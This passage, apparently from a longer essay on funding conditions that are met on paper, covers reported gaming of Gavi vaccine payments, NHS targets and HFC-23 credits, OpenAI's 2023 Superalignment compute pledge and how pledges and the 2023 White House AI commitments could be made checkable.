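The money may still have raised vaccination coverage. *Effect of the Global Alliance for Vaccines and Immunisation* (2006), an earlier independent assessment, compared coverage from 1995 to 2004 with Gavi's spending per surviving child. In countries that started with coverage of 65% or less, higher spending was associated with significantly higher coverage. The researchers found no such effect in countries that started higher. They used government reports and WHO and UNICEF estimates, so over-reporting could have produced some of the result.

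*Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, a later study, avoids this problem by repeating its analysis with household surveys. It estimated that vaccination against the same three diseases rose by 8.2 percentage points in countries eligible for Gavi's support, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 14.0. This estimate covers all of Gavi's help, including the vaccines themselves, and doesn't isolate the effect of the $20 payments. Most likely, many more children were vaccinated, but governments reported a considerably larger increase than the real one.

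Gavi later extended its data requirements to every kind of support, whether or not a grant rewarded results. By March 2019, countries had to review the quality of their immunisation data every year, assess it in more depth periodically and have a plan for improving it (Gavi, 2019). These requirements don't settle which figure a funder should base payments on, and paying on survey data has its own drawbacks.

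### Targets in the English health service

The Gavi case shows how large a gap can become, but the English National Health Service provides more detail on how one arises inside a clinic. From 2001 the government gave each health organisation a yearly rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of them key. By the middle of the decade the system covered about 600 organisations. The government published the ratings, and managers with poor ones risked losing their jobs, a regime Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror".

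Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients in emergency departments stayed longer than four hours, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services had long had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening cases within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some reached only 40%, but after this became a key target in 2002, even the worst reached nearly 70%.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they serve as a rough comparison group for England. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In the other three countries, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients on the list had waited that long, and these shares had generally not improved.

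Much of the English data came from the organisations that the government was rating, and other sources showed worse performance. For 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients also reported an improvement, but a much smaller one than hospitals did.

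Investigators found nearly all the techniques in use:

- In a third of ambulance services, staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. A chart of the times showed a spike at eight minutes, which is the bunching that the threshold model predicts.
- The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and services also disagreed about when the clock started.
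- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of their entering the building.
- To meet a rule that emergency patients must be in a bed within 12 hours, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period of measurement.

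Ambulance services also faced strong allegations that they had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where an eight-minute response is easier to achieve. There was some anecdotal evidence that surgeons avoided high-risk patients once their patients' death rates became public. Only about 2% of patients died, so for a surgeon with 100 operations a year, one extra death would raise the rate from 2% to 3%.

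The worst documented harm came from neglecting work that the targets left out. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This is the multitask problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and it could have happened even if the hospital reported its waiting times accurately.

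Nobody knows how common such practices were, because nobody audited the figures systematically. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Bevan and Hood add that a suspicious observer could read the lack of audits as deliberate, since a close look might have cast doubt on the reported successes. They compare the situation with the Soviet system, where supervisors had a stake in the same indicators as the enterprises they oversaw, and knowingly allowed gaming instead of checking it.

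Bevan and Hood conclude that the improvements were dramatic on paper but that nobody can say how much was genuine. LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the approach worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". His view has some support from the record on long waits, which almost vanished in England but persisted in the rest of the United Kingdom. Adjusted waiting lists probably account for some of the difference. But when auditors made spot checks at 41 English hospital organisations in 2002, they found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three, which seems too few to explain a difference that large.

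### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Gavi could have reduced its losses with better counting. In the carbon credit market, some chemical plants earned money for gas they really had destroyed, so miscounting was not the main problem.

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, industrialised countries could meet part of their climate obligations by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit represented one tonne of avoided carbon dioxide emissions, or the equivalent in other gases. Some projects burned HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* puts the warming effect of HFC-23 at about 12,000 times that of carbon dioxide over 20 years, so each tonne destroyed earned many credits.

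Burning the gas was also cheap, costing less than €1 per credit when credits sold for as much as €24, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016). Nineteen projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of all that the mechanism issued. The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) acknowledged in its *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant.

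If a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and waste gas amounts to 1.5% of output, it has 150 tonnes to burn. If it runs less carefully and waste rises to 3%, it has 300 tonnes. By Carbon Brief's figure, the extra 150 tonnes bring in about 1.8 million credits. At €10 each, the plant earns €18 million for waste it need not have produced and pays less than €1.8 million to destroy it.

The scheme's designers had anticipated this and limited how much waste could earn credits. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, describes the rule in its submission *AM0001 Revision request* (2010). A plant could claim credits for waste up to 3% of its output or its lowest yearly rate in a three-year period between 2000 and 2004, whichever was lower. A plant without past data could claim up to 1.5%. The limit stopped plants from raising their waste indefinitely, but it gave them no reason to go below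 it, and a plant that had been wasteful throughout the base period got a higher limit.

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found in the projects' own data that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it than when they could. Their total refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. Demand for refrigerant would not easily explain either pattern.

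The UN board in charge suspended the crediting method in 2010, and by 2011 it was considering a limit of 1.0% or 1.2%. The European Union and New Zealand banned the credits from their carbon markets.

Carbon Pulse reports that researchers at Resources for the Future, an American think tank, later offered a partial defence. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. Some received too many credits because they had raised production during the base period, while others received too few because the limits were set below the waste rates they would otherwise have had. The two errors nearly cancelled out, so the projects as a group may have cut emissions by about as much as they claimed.

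This counts in the scheme's favour, but it is compatible with Schneider's findings, because plants can respond to a bad incentive even if the regulator has set the overall total about right, whether by luck or caution. The researchers also warned that the result might not apply elsewhere, because plants accepted too few credits only when burning the gas was extremely cheap.

A sister scheme, Joint Implementation, allowed countries with their own emissions targets to host projects, and Russia was one of the largest hosts. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 and another potent gas removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011, then raised production of the gases to unprecedented levels. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that at least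 two of the plants did not increase output of their main product to match.

In principle the host government had a reason to prevent this, since it had to cancel one of its own emission allowances for each credit it issued. If a project exaggerated its reductions, the country would have to make up the difference. But Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, found that about 95% of credits came from countries with a large surplus of allowances, which gave up almost nothing by cancelling a few more. They judged about three-quarters of the scheme's credits unlikely to represent additional reductions, and concluded that oversight by the host country alone was not enough.

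### Whether anyone meant to deceive

A gap between a report and a survey shows that at least one of them is wrong. If the gap grows when payments begin, the payments probably contributed to it. Neither fact shows that anyone lied. Lim told the University of Washington that his team did not know exactly why the gaps were so large. He suggested that the causes might be incorrect or incomplete records in health centres and pressure on staff to meet their supervisors' targets. His co-author Christopher Murray described an incentive to over-report "either intentionally or unintentionally".

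Honest staff can produce a biased total if money leads them to check selectively. A ministry expecting a reward may query every district whose figure looks low, recover missing tally sheets, and leave suspiciously high figures alone. Each correction makes one district's figure more accurate, but together they raise the national total. Ronveaux and colleagues found over-reporting in 40% of the health units they audited and under-reporting in 7%. The cause was often a lost tally sheet, which left the auditors unable to tell whether the doses recorded on it were real.

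When recorded ambulance times cluster at eight minutes, somebody must have changed them, though that person may have been following instructions. Auditors found that nine English hospital organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records. The cases ranged from junior staff following an incorrect procedure to apparently deliberate manipulation.

Intent is similarly hard to prove in the case of the Russian plants. Their operators removed safeguards from the documents and then produced more gas, which looks planned. But Anja Kollmuss, who studied the plants with Schneider, told reporters that "we can not prove the fraud" (The Daily Star, *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*). She could show only that production rose as soon as the plants could gain credits from it. An investigator would need internal messages or witnesses to prove intent, but a funder can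 correct an overpayment without either.

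## How compute pledges and compute grants can be met on paper

The governments that Gavi paid had to report a number, which researchers could compare with household surveys, but a company that promises compute may never have to report one. The best-documented case is a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the announcement, contains two versions of the compute pledge. The first paragraph introduces the team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". A later passage dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next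 four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and adds that OpenAI expects many teams to contribute.

Journalists disagreed from the start about what OpenAI's promise meant. The Decoder took it to mean a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that day. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. In a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike shortened the promise to "20% of compute is not a small amount".

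The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024, days after both leaders had left, Fortune reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team without ever giving it close to a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Fortune's sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team, all anonymous. The team got its compute through the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. One source said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

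Two months later, five US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask whether the company planned to honour its commitment of 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and by what steps (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving a figure by answering yes.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, which he described as covering safety research over multiple years. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. The next day, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company, as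 NDTV reported. He omitted the original pledge's words "secured to date". Neither man disclosed how much compute safety work had used so far.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised. According to Tech Brew, they reported that the Superalignment team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This agrees with Kahn's account and adds a number, though the two reports may share sources.

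### What a fifth could mean

The readings differ by a large factor because AI companies add compute so quickly. Suppose a company can use *C* units of compute in the first year, and its capacity triples every year (an invented rate, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). Over the first four years it has *C*, 3*C*, 9*C* and 27*C*, or 40*C* in total.

| What the company gives to safety | Compute over four years | Share of the four-year total |
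|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything it has each year | 8*C* | 20% |
| A fifth of what it had under contract at the start, if that was *C* for the first year and 3*C* for each later year | 2*C* | 5% |
| A fifth of its original capacity, every year | 0.8*C* | 2% |
| A twentieth of its original capacity, every year | 0.2*C* | 0.5% |

The first reading requires 40 times as much compute as the last. The last two differ because "compute" can mean a set of machines or an amount of work. A fifth of the company's original machines, set aside for four years, would do 0.2*C* of work each year, while a fifth of one year's work, spread over four years, is 0.05*C* a year.

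Timing also gives a company more leeway. If it gave nothing for three years, it could still deliver the whole 0.8*C* in the fourth by using 3% of that year's capacity, or 0.2*C* by using less than 1%.

If the New Yorker's figure refers to OpenAI's total capacity during the team's ten months, the team would have received 1% to 2% of the first year's capacity, or 0.01*C* to 0.02*C* in the example. Even the least generous reading of the pledge requires 0.05*C* in that year if the compute is spread evenly. The team would therefore have received less than half of what any reading requires on an even schedule, but OpenAI had never promised an even schedule.

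### Whether OpenAI broke its promise

OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to meet its pledge. Before then, it can answer any complaint about the amount by saying that the rest is still to come. It also said that many teams would contribute, so a shortfall in one team does not establish a shortfall across the company. Outsiders therefore cannot show a literal breach before the deadline, and will need OpenAI's internal records to show one afterwards. As of November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published any accounting of the pledge.

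The case that OpenAI broke the spirit of the promise is much stronger. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and used the same announcement to recruit for it. Researchers who joined would reasonably have expected the compute to be there when they started. By Kahn's account, the company turned down the team's requests while the team's share was far below the promised fifth, and the shortage stopped its more ambitious projects. OpenAI had also set a four-year deadline for the research, so compute that arrived in the last few months could have done little to help meet it.

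The accounts critical of OpenAI come from anonymous sources and disagree on some points, such as whether the shortage began before or after the boardroom fight of November 2023, in which Sutskever voted to fire Altman. A company may also have good reasons to move research between teams. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for future ones.

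Counting safety work of every kind toward the fifth of compute that OpenAI pledged would fit poorly with the pledge's original text. In 2023 OpenAI described the Superalignment team's work as an addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts both, it has made the promise much easier to keep.

With a broad enough definition of safety, compute used for ordinary operations, such as monitoring, could satisfy the narrower readings of the pledge. According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI introduced a system in August 2026 that monitors its riskiest work for dangerous behaviour and adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers. In the invented example, August 2026 falls in the fourth year, when capacity is 27*C*. If such a system covered 4*C* of work, about 15% of that year's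 capacity, it would use 0.8*C*. That equals a fifth of the original capacity in each of the four years, with none of it used for research on superintelligence. Monitoring may well be a better use of the chips than that research, and there is no sign that OpenAI counts it toward the pledge.

### What a checkable pledge has to state

Each gap in the OpenAI case corresponds to something the company could have written down. A pledge that an outsider can check needs at least the following:

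- A denominator. The company should say whether the share is of its present machines, its contracted supply or everything it uses, and whether compute for customers counts.
- A period, with a start date and an end date.
- A schedule of amounts due each quarter or year, so that a shortfall shows up while someone can still correct it.
- A definition of eligible work, with examples of what does not count. Monitoring, routine product testing and work that mainly improves the product are the likely disputes.
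- A named person or group that controls the allocation. Kahn's sources thought that once Sutskever had gone, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its share. A reserved allocation would not have depended on one person's influence.
- A meter, meaning a stated unit and a record of use.
- Publication of the result at fixed dates, including any shortfall.

The unit used to measure compute matters because some chips are faster than others. If a company has 50 new chips and 50 old ones, and a new chip does four times as much work, then giving the safety team 20 of the old chips provides 20% of the chip-hours but only 8% of the computing power. This is why The New Yorker's detail about the oldest hardware matters. A company could also make chips "available" when nobody can use them, so the record should show compute used as well as compute offered.

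A pledge with all seven elements might promise that in every quarter from January 2027 to December 2030, at least 10% of all the computing operations the company runs, on its own or rented chips, will go to alignment research as defined in an annex. The head of that research would assign the compute, and the company would publish the logged total within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The percentage is smaller than OpenAI's, but in the invented example it comes to 4*C*, five times as much as providing a fifth of the original capacity every year.

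*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a single AI developer and finds that committing early to a constant rule loses little across the technologies it tries, unless safety work also advances model capability. This tests a version of the objection that a company cannot sensibly fix a schedule years before it knows which safety research will work. When the safety compute is diverted from customers, the best plan in the model also uses more of it early, relative to what customers use, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. On that result, a pledge that leaves most of the compute to its last year delivers less safety and is also harder to check. Gan's numbers rest on assumed risks, so they support the direction of the argument better than any particular schedule.

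Even a perfectly kept pledge of this kind guarantees only that compute is used, not that the research is useful. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can make models more capable. A manager short of the quota in December can relabel a project that was already planned, or run a large experiment that nobody needs. Safety work that depends mostly on people's time would add little to the total, so a quota could shift researchers toward questions that use many chips. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem again, and a reason to keep the quota modest and judge the research separately.

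### Later pledges, proposals and measurements

Gan also cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A budget share counts salaries, so it doesn't penalise work that needs few chips, but it is a poor measure of compute. If a company's $9 billion R&D budget were split into $3 billion for staff and $6 billion for compute, it could reach a third by spending $2 billion on safety staff and $1 billion on safety compute, which is only a sixth of its research compute. "Ethical use" is also broad enough that a company could probably move existing legal, policy and product work into it. A third is a reasonable starting point, but a company that adopted it would still have to settle most of the list above.

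Pledges of money are easier to state because a sum in dollars doesn't change meaning as the company grows. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised to grant $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Anyone will be able to check in spring 2027 whether it did. The previous October the foundation had committed $25 billion to similar causes without giving a time frame, so it can't miss a deadline on that commitment. The foundation must also file tax returns, which provide a measure of its grants that it did not design. They show that it granted $7.6 million in 2024, so the one-year pledge is more than 130 times that amount. The returns won't show whether the grants did any good.

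*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks AI companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. The author puts the strongest public model at 169 and chose 25% by analogy with nuclear plants, where safety takes up at least 20% to 30% of capital costs. An outside research group, Epoch AI, calculates the index, so companies don't calculate their own scores. But a company could stay below 205 by keeping its best model for internal use, where no outsider can score it. An index score is also a poor guide to danger, and the author admits that the link between the two is heavily simplified. The 25% commitment would also need the same definitions as OpenAI's 20% pledge.

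Anthropic has gone further than most in publishing figures, although it has not promised safety work any particular share of its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, includes a measure of how it allocates compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For R&D carried out by AI systems, the share was about 12%. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

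This gives a denominator, a period and a result, which is more than OpenAI has given in three years. But the period is only one week, and Anthropic chose it. A single week can be unusual by chance, and a company that knew which week would count could move safety jobs into it, as English hospitals moved staff into the week when they were measured. Anthropic plans to publish regularly, which would reduce both problems.

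The denominator also changed once the figures reached the press. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described them as 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". Anthropic had measured the share of its R&D compute that went to safety work in general. If R&D takes 70% of a company's compute, 6% of R&D compute is about 4% of the total. The more flattering version could have spread without anyone intending to mislead.

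In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a more demanding scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every computing job in a database, recording the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and kind of work. It would weight the chips by type, sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals. The scheme is meant to verify a slowdown in capability research, but the same log would also work for checking a safety pledge. Dean and Larsen do not think basic logging would hold up against companies with a strong reason to cheat, though they argue that tighter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means percentage points of a company's total compute, the error would be larger than Anthropic's whole safety share, so the method would suit a large quota better than a small one.

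Companies have also begun to open their work to outside assessment. Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators who will monitor its published measures, including the one for compute. OpenAI started a first round of assessments with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Those are arguably more important than a compute share, but an assessor who studies only them would not learn whether OpenAI is on course to keep its 2023 promise.

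### Compute granted on safety conditions

In the cases so far, the promisor owed compute to its own safety researchers. In other proposals, one party would supply another with compute or access to AI models on condition that the recipient behaves safely. The recipient might be a state or a laboratory, as in the earlier example of a foundation that releases compute in quarterly tranches.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses two reasons for sharing the benefits of AI between countries. The first is fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk from AI development. The second is exchange. Many international agreements are deals, including the Nagoya Protocol, which, roughly speaking, lets countries obtain payment for their genetic resources. In an AI deal, a state might receive compute in return for limits on what it trains. If the recipient misses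 its condition, a donor that regards the grant as a trade can stop it, but a donor that has called the grant a matter of fairness will find it awkward to withhold what it said it owed.

Suppose a rich country offers a poorer one 10,000 chips for medical and agricultural research, provided that the recipient trains no model above an agreed size and protects the models it has from theft. Someone would then have to verify several facts:

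- whether the recipient met the safety conditions before the first chips arrived, and still meets them;
- whether the chips are where the recipient says they are, and whether it has resold or lent any of them;
- what the recipient runs on them;
- what it runs on all its other chips;
- whether the donor delivered the number and quality of chips it promised.

A donor could easily overlook the recipient's other chips. A laboratory might have 1,000 chips and use 200 of them for safety research. A foundation gives it another 200 for safety research only. The laboratory moves its safety team to the new chips and uses the 200 old ones for product development. It can truthfully report that it uses every donated chip for safety research, and it has met the condition in full, but it does no more safety research than before. Aid donors call this problem fungibility. It is hard to avoid in AI because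 companies can usually shift compute between uses. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its own compute as "a single, fungible pool". To know what its grant achieved, the foundation would have to see how the laboratory used all 1,200 chips and compare this with what the laboratory would have done without the grant.

How much the donor can check depends on the form of the grant. If the donor ships the chips, it relies on inspections and the recipient's logs. If it keeps them in its own data centre and rents out time, it can measure use directly and cut off access. It can also offer the use of a finished model over the internet, an option that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers for an international AI project. The recipient then cannot train anything dangerous on the donor's chips, but it depends on the donor and gives up much of its privacy. None of these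 arrangements lets a donor take back a model that the recipient has already trained and copied, so the important checks have to come before each tranche.

Some of the methods already exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, cites the UK and US AI safety institutes' joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models as evidence that public bodies can audit developers. But those tests examined how models behave and would not reveal what a state does with its chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster work on verification technology so that parties that distrust each other can make agreements. They also want companies to have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work once AI research passes a danger threshold, which they think will be impossible without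 preparation now.

A joint institution would make some of these checks unnecessary. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines an international safety project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with its own large supply of compute and staff from many countries. The project would run the chips itself, so its funders would not have to trust a distant recipient's account of them. They would still have to judge whether the research was good, and the project would depend on AI companies giving it access to their models.

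### Legal duties that depend on training compute

Some laws also impose duties based on an amount of compute that the developer counts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning in the count. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. If fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data added another 15%, the total would be just over it, so the developer's decision about what to include would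 determine whether the presumption applied. As with the district at 89% coverage, a developer close to the threshold has the most to gain from a favourable count. Cloud providers are a possible second source for regulators, since Gan cites research showing that they can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, but this doesn't help when a developer owns its data centres.

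## How a condition is met in form without a change in practice

A compute pledge concerns a quantity that an outsider with the right records could add up. But many conditions require a policy, an office or a procedure, and the party bound by them can put all of these in place without changing how it works.

Suppose the donor in the measles example learns that a district's vaccine spoiled in a warm storeroom, and makes next year's grant conditional on proper cold storage. The donor works in the capital, so it asks for evidence it can review there: a written storage policy, the name of the officer in charge and the minutes of four review meetings. These take the health office a few days of clerical work. Keeping the storeroom cold takes a generator, fuel and someone to read the thermometer at night, which might cost $60,000 a year. A poor office will probably do the paperwork first, and once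 it receives the grant, it has no further reason under the agreement to buy the generator. This can happen without anyone lying, and the officer may sincerely intend to buy one.

The donor has its own reasons to prefer conditions that can be met with a document. Both sides can agree on whether a policy exists and when someone signed it, and an official who must justify the payment to an auditor can put a copy in the file. Conduct is harder to verify because it changes from day to day, someone has to travel to see it, and two observers may disagree about whether it is good enough. A donor that wants a milestone nobody can dispute will therefore tend to choose one that reveals little about conduct.

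### Decoupling and isomorphic mimicry

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this pattern in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), where they tried to explain why organisations in the same field have such similar formal structures, even when the structures do little for the work. They argued that a school or hospital depends on outsiders for money, staff and permission to operate, and that those outsiders expect a proper one to have things like certified staff, a planning department and an evaluation procedure. Having these things brings support whether or not they are useful.

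When the approved structure gets in the way of the work or costs too much to run as described, many organisations keep it for outsiders to see and let their staff work as they think best. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Several habits sustain it. Managers leave professionals alone, state goals vaguely and count activities instead of results. A hospital, for example, reports how many patients it treated, not how many it cured. Inspections become ceremonial because thorough ones could embarrass everybody, and people at each level assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith.

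Decoupling can also protect good work from a bad rule. If a donor demands a forty-page report every month, a clinic may serve its patients best by having one clerk write it while the nurses work as they did before. Finding a gap between paperwork and practice is therefore not enough to tell which of them should change.

The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock applied the idea to governments, most fully in *Building State Capability* (2017), and call it isomorphic mimicry. The term comes partly from biology, where some harmless snakes escape predators because their coloured bands resemble those of venomous ones. A ministry can similarly gain money and protection by adopting the laws, agencies and organisation charts of a capable state.

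Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also explain why this can go on for decades. If donors reward familiar forms, a ministry that copies them keeps its funding, while one that tries something unfamiliar risks losing it, even if its method works better. The first ministry can complete one reform after another without getting any better at its job. They advise funders to start from a problem that local officials want to solve and to judge whether it is shrinking. This test is harder to satisfy with documents, but it requires a measure of the problem, and Goodhart's law applies to that measure too.

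### Reforms promised for loans

Since about 1980 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have made many of their loans conditional on policy reforms. They release the money in stages, or require "prior actions", which a government must complete before the lender's board approves the loan. A new law suits both sides as a condition, because parliament can pass it by an agreed date and the lender's staff can check it by reading the text. But the lender may not find out whether officials apply the law until years after the government has received the money.

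In the crudest cases, the recipient adopted a reform, collected the payment and then reversed the reform. The economist Paul Collier reported in the 1990s that Kenya's government had done this four times in fifteen years with the same agricultural reform, which the World Bank paid for each time.

Uganda passed anti-corruption reforms that it only partly carried out. Over two decades, with support from the World Bank and other donors, it set up an anti-corruption inspectorate and adopted rules on disclosing leaders' assets and a modern procurement law. A lender that checked only the laws would have found nearly everything it asked for. Around 2010 the research group Global Integrity, which scores a country's laws separately from how officials apply them, gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws close to 100 points out of 100 and its practice only about half that.

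These scores are expert judgements, and half the maximum score for practice is still well above zero. Laws may also have to come first, since a prosecutor cannot enforce a rule that does not exist. But a lender that paid for the laws alone would have paid the same amount whether a government enforced them fully or not at all.

### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies have made comparable promises to governments, in return for goodwill instead of loans. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society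 and apply AI to major social problems. The White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They scored all 16 companies on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

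The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. That average counts Palantir as a zero, but a detailed score sheet in the same paper gives it full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing on protecting model weights that satisfied the researchers.

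Companies did best on steps that take little effort and are publicly visible. All 16 earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also serves as marketing. They also all earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium at the US AI Safety Institute. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk the commitments name. The pattern is consistent with decoupling. But the scoring method would produce some of it anyway, because it is harder to prove a team's authority in public than to show that a report was published.

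Some companies earned points without doing anything. The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies received all four points because they made no models that produce either, and this added 13 percentage points to their overall scores. Others got credit for a good step despite doing something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave such credit deliberately, because the promise to "protect children" was too vague to support a stricter test.

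The July 2023 promises also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind its rivals could have released a new model every few months without the commitments ever applying. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

### What a zero means, and how to raise it

A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence from the company itself. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well and say little about how, since a detailed description could help a thief. Even so, each of the three points for protecting weights went to at least one company, so it must be possible to publish something useful without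 giving much away.

A point is similarly weak evidence that a company kept its promise. The researchers used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because companies then "control their scores by deciding what information to publish", but it also makes the scores easy to influence. A company that scores zero on model weights gains three points, and 10 percentage points overall, if it publishes a few convincing paragraphs about secure storage, limited access and a programme for detecting insider threats. If it spends $50 million on better security and publishes nothing, its score doesn't change.

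The researchers made this harder by asking for specifics. To earn the point on trust and safety teams, a company had to name its team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. They rejected Meta's claim that it had shared information about risks by publishing material on its models, because they counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They also rejected Salesforce's rewards for people who find security flaws, because the company had not stated that the scheme covered its AI systems. A company could still pass most of these tests by wording its statements carefully, without changing its practice.

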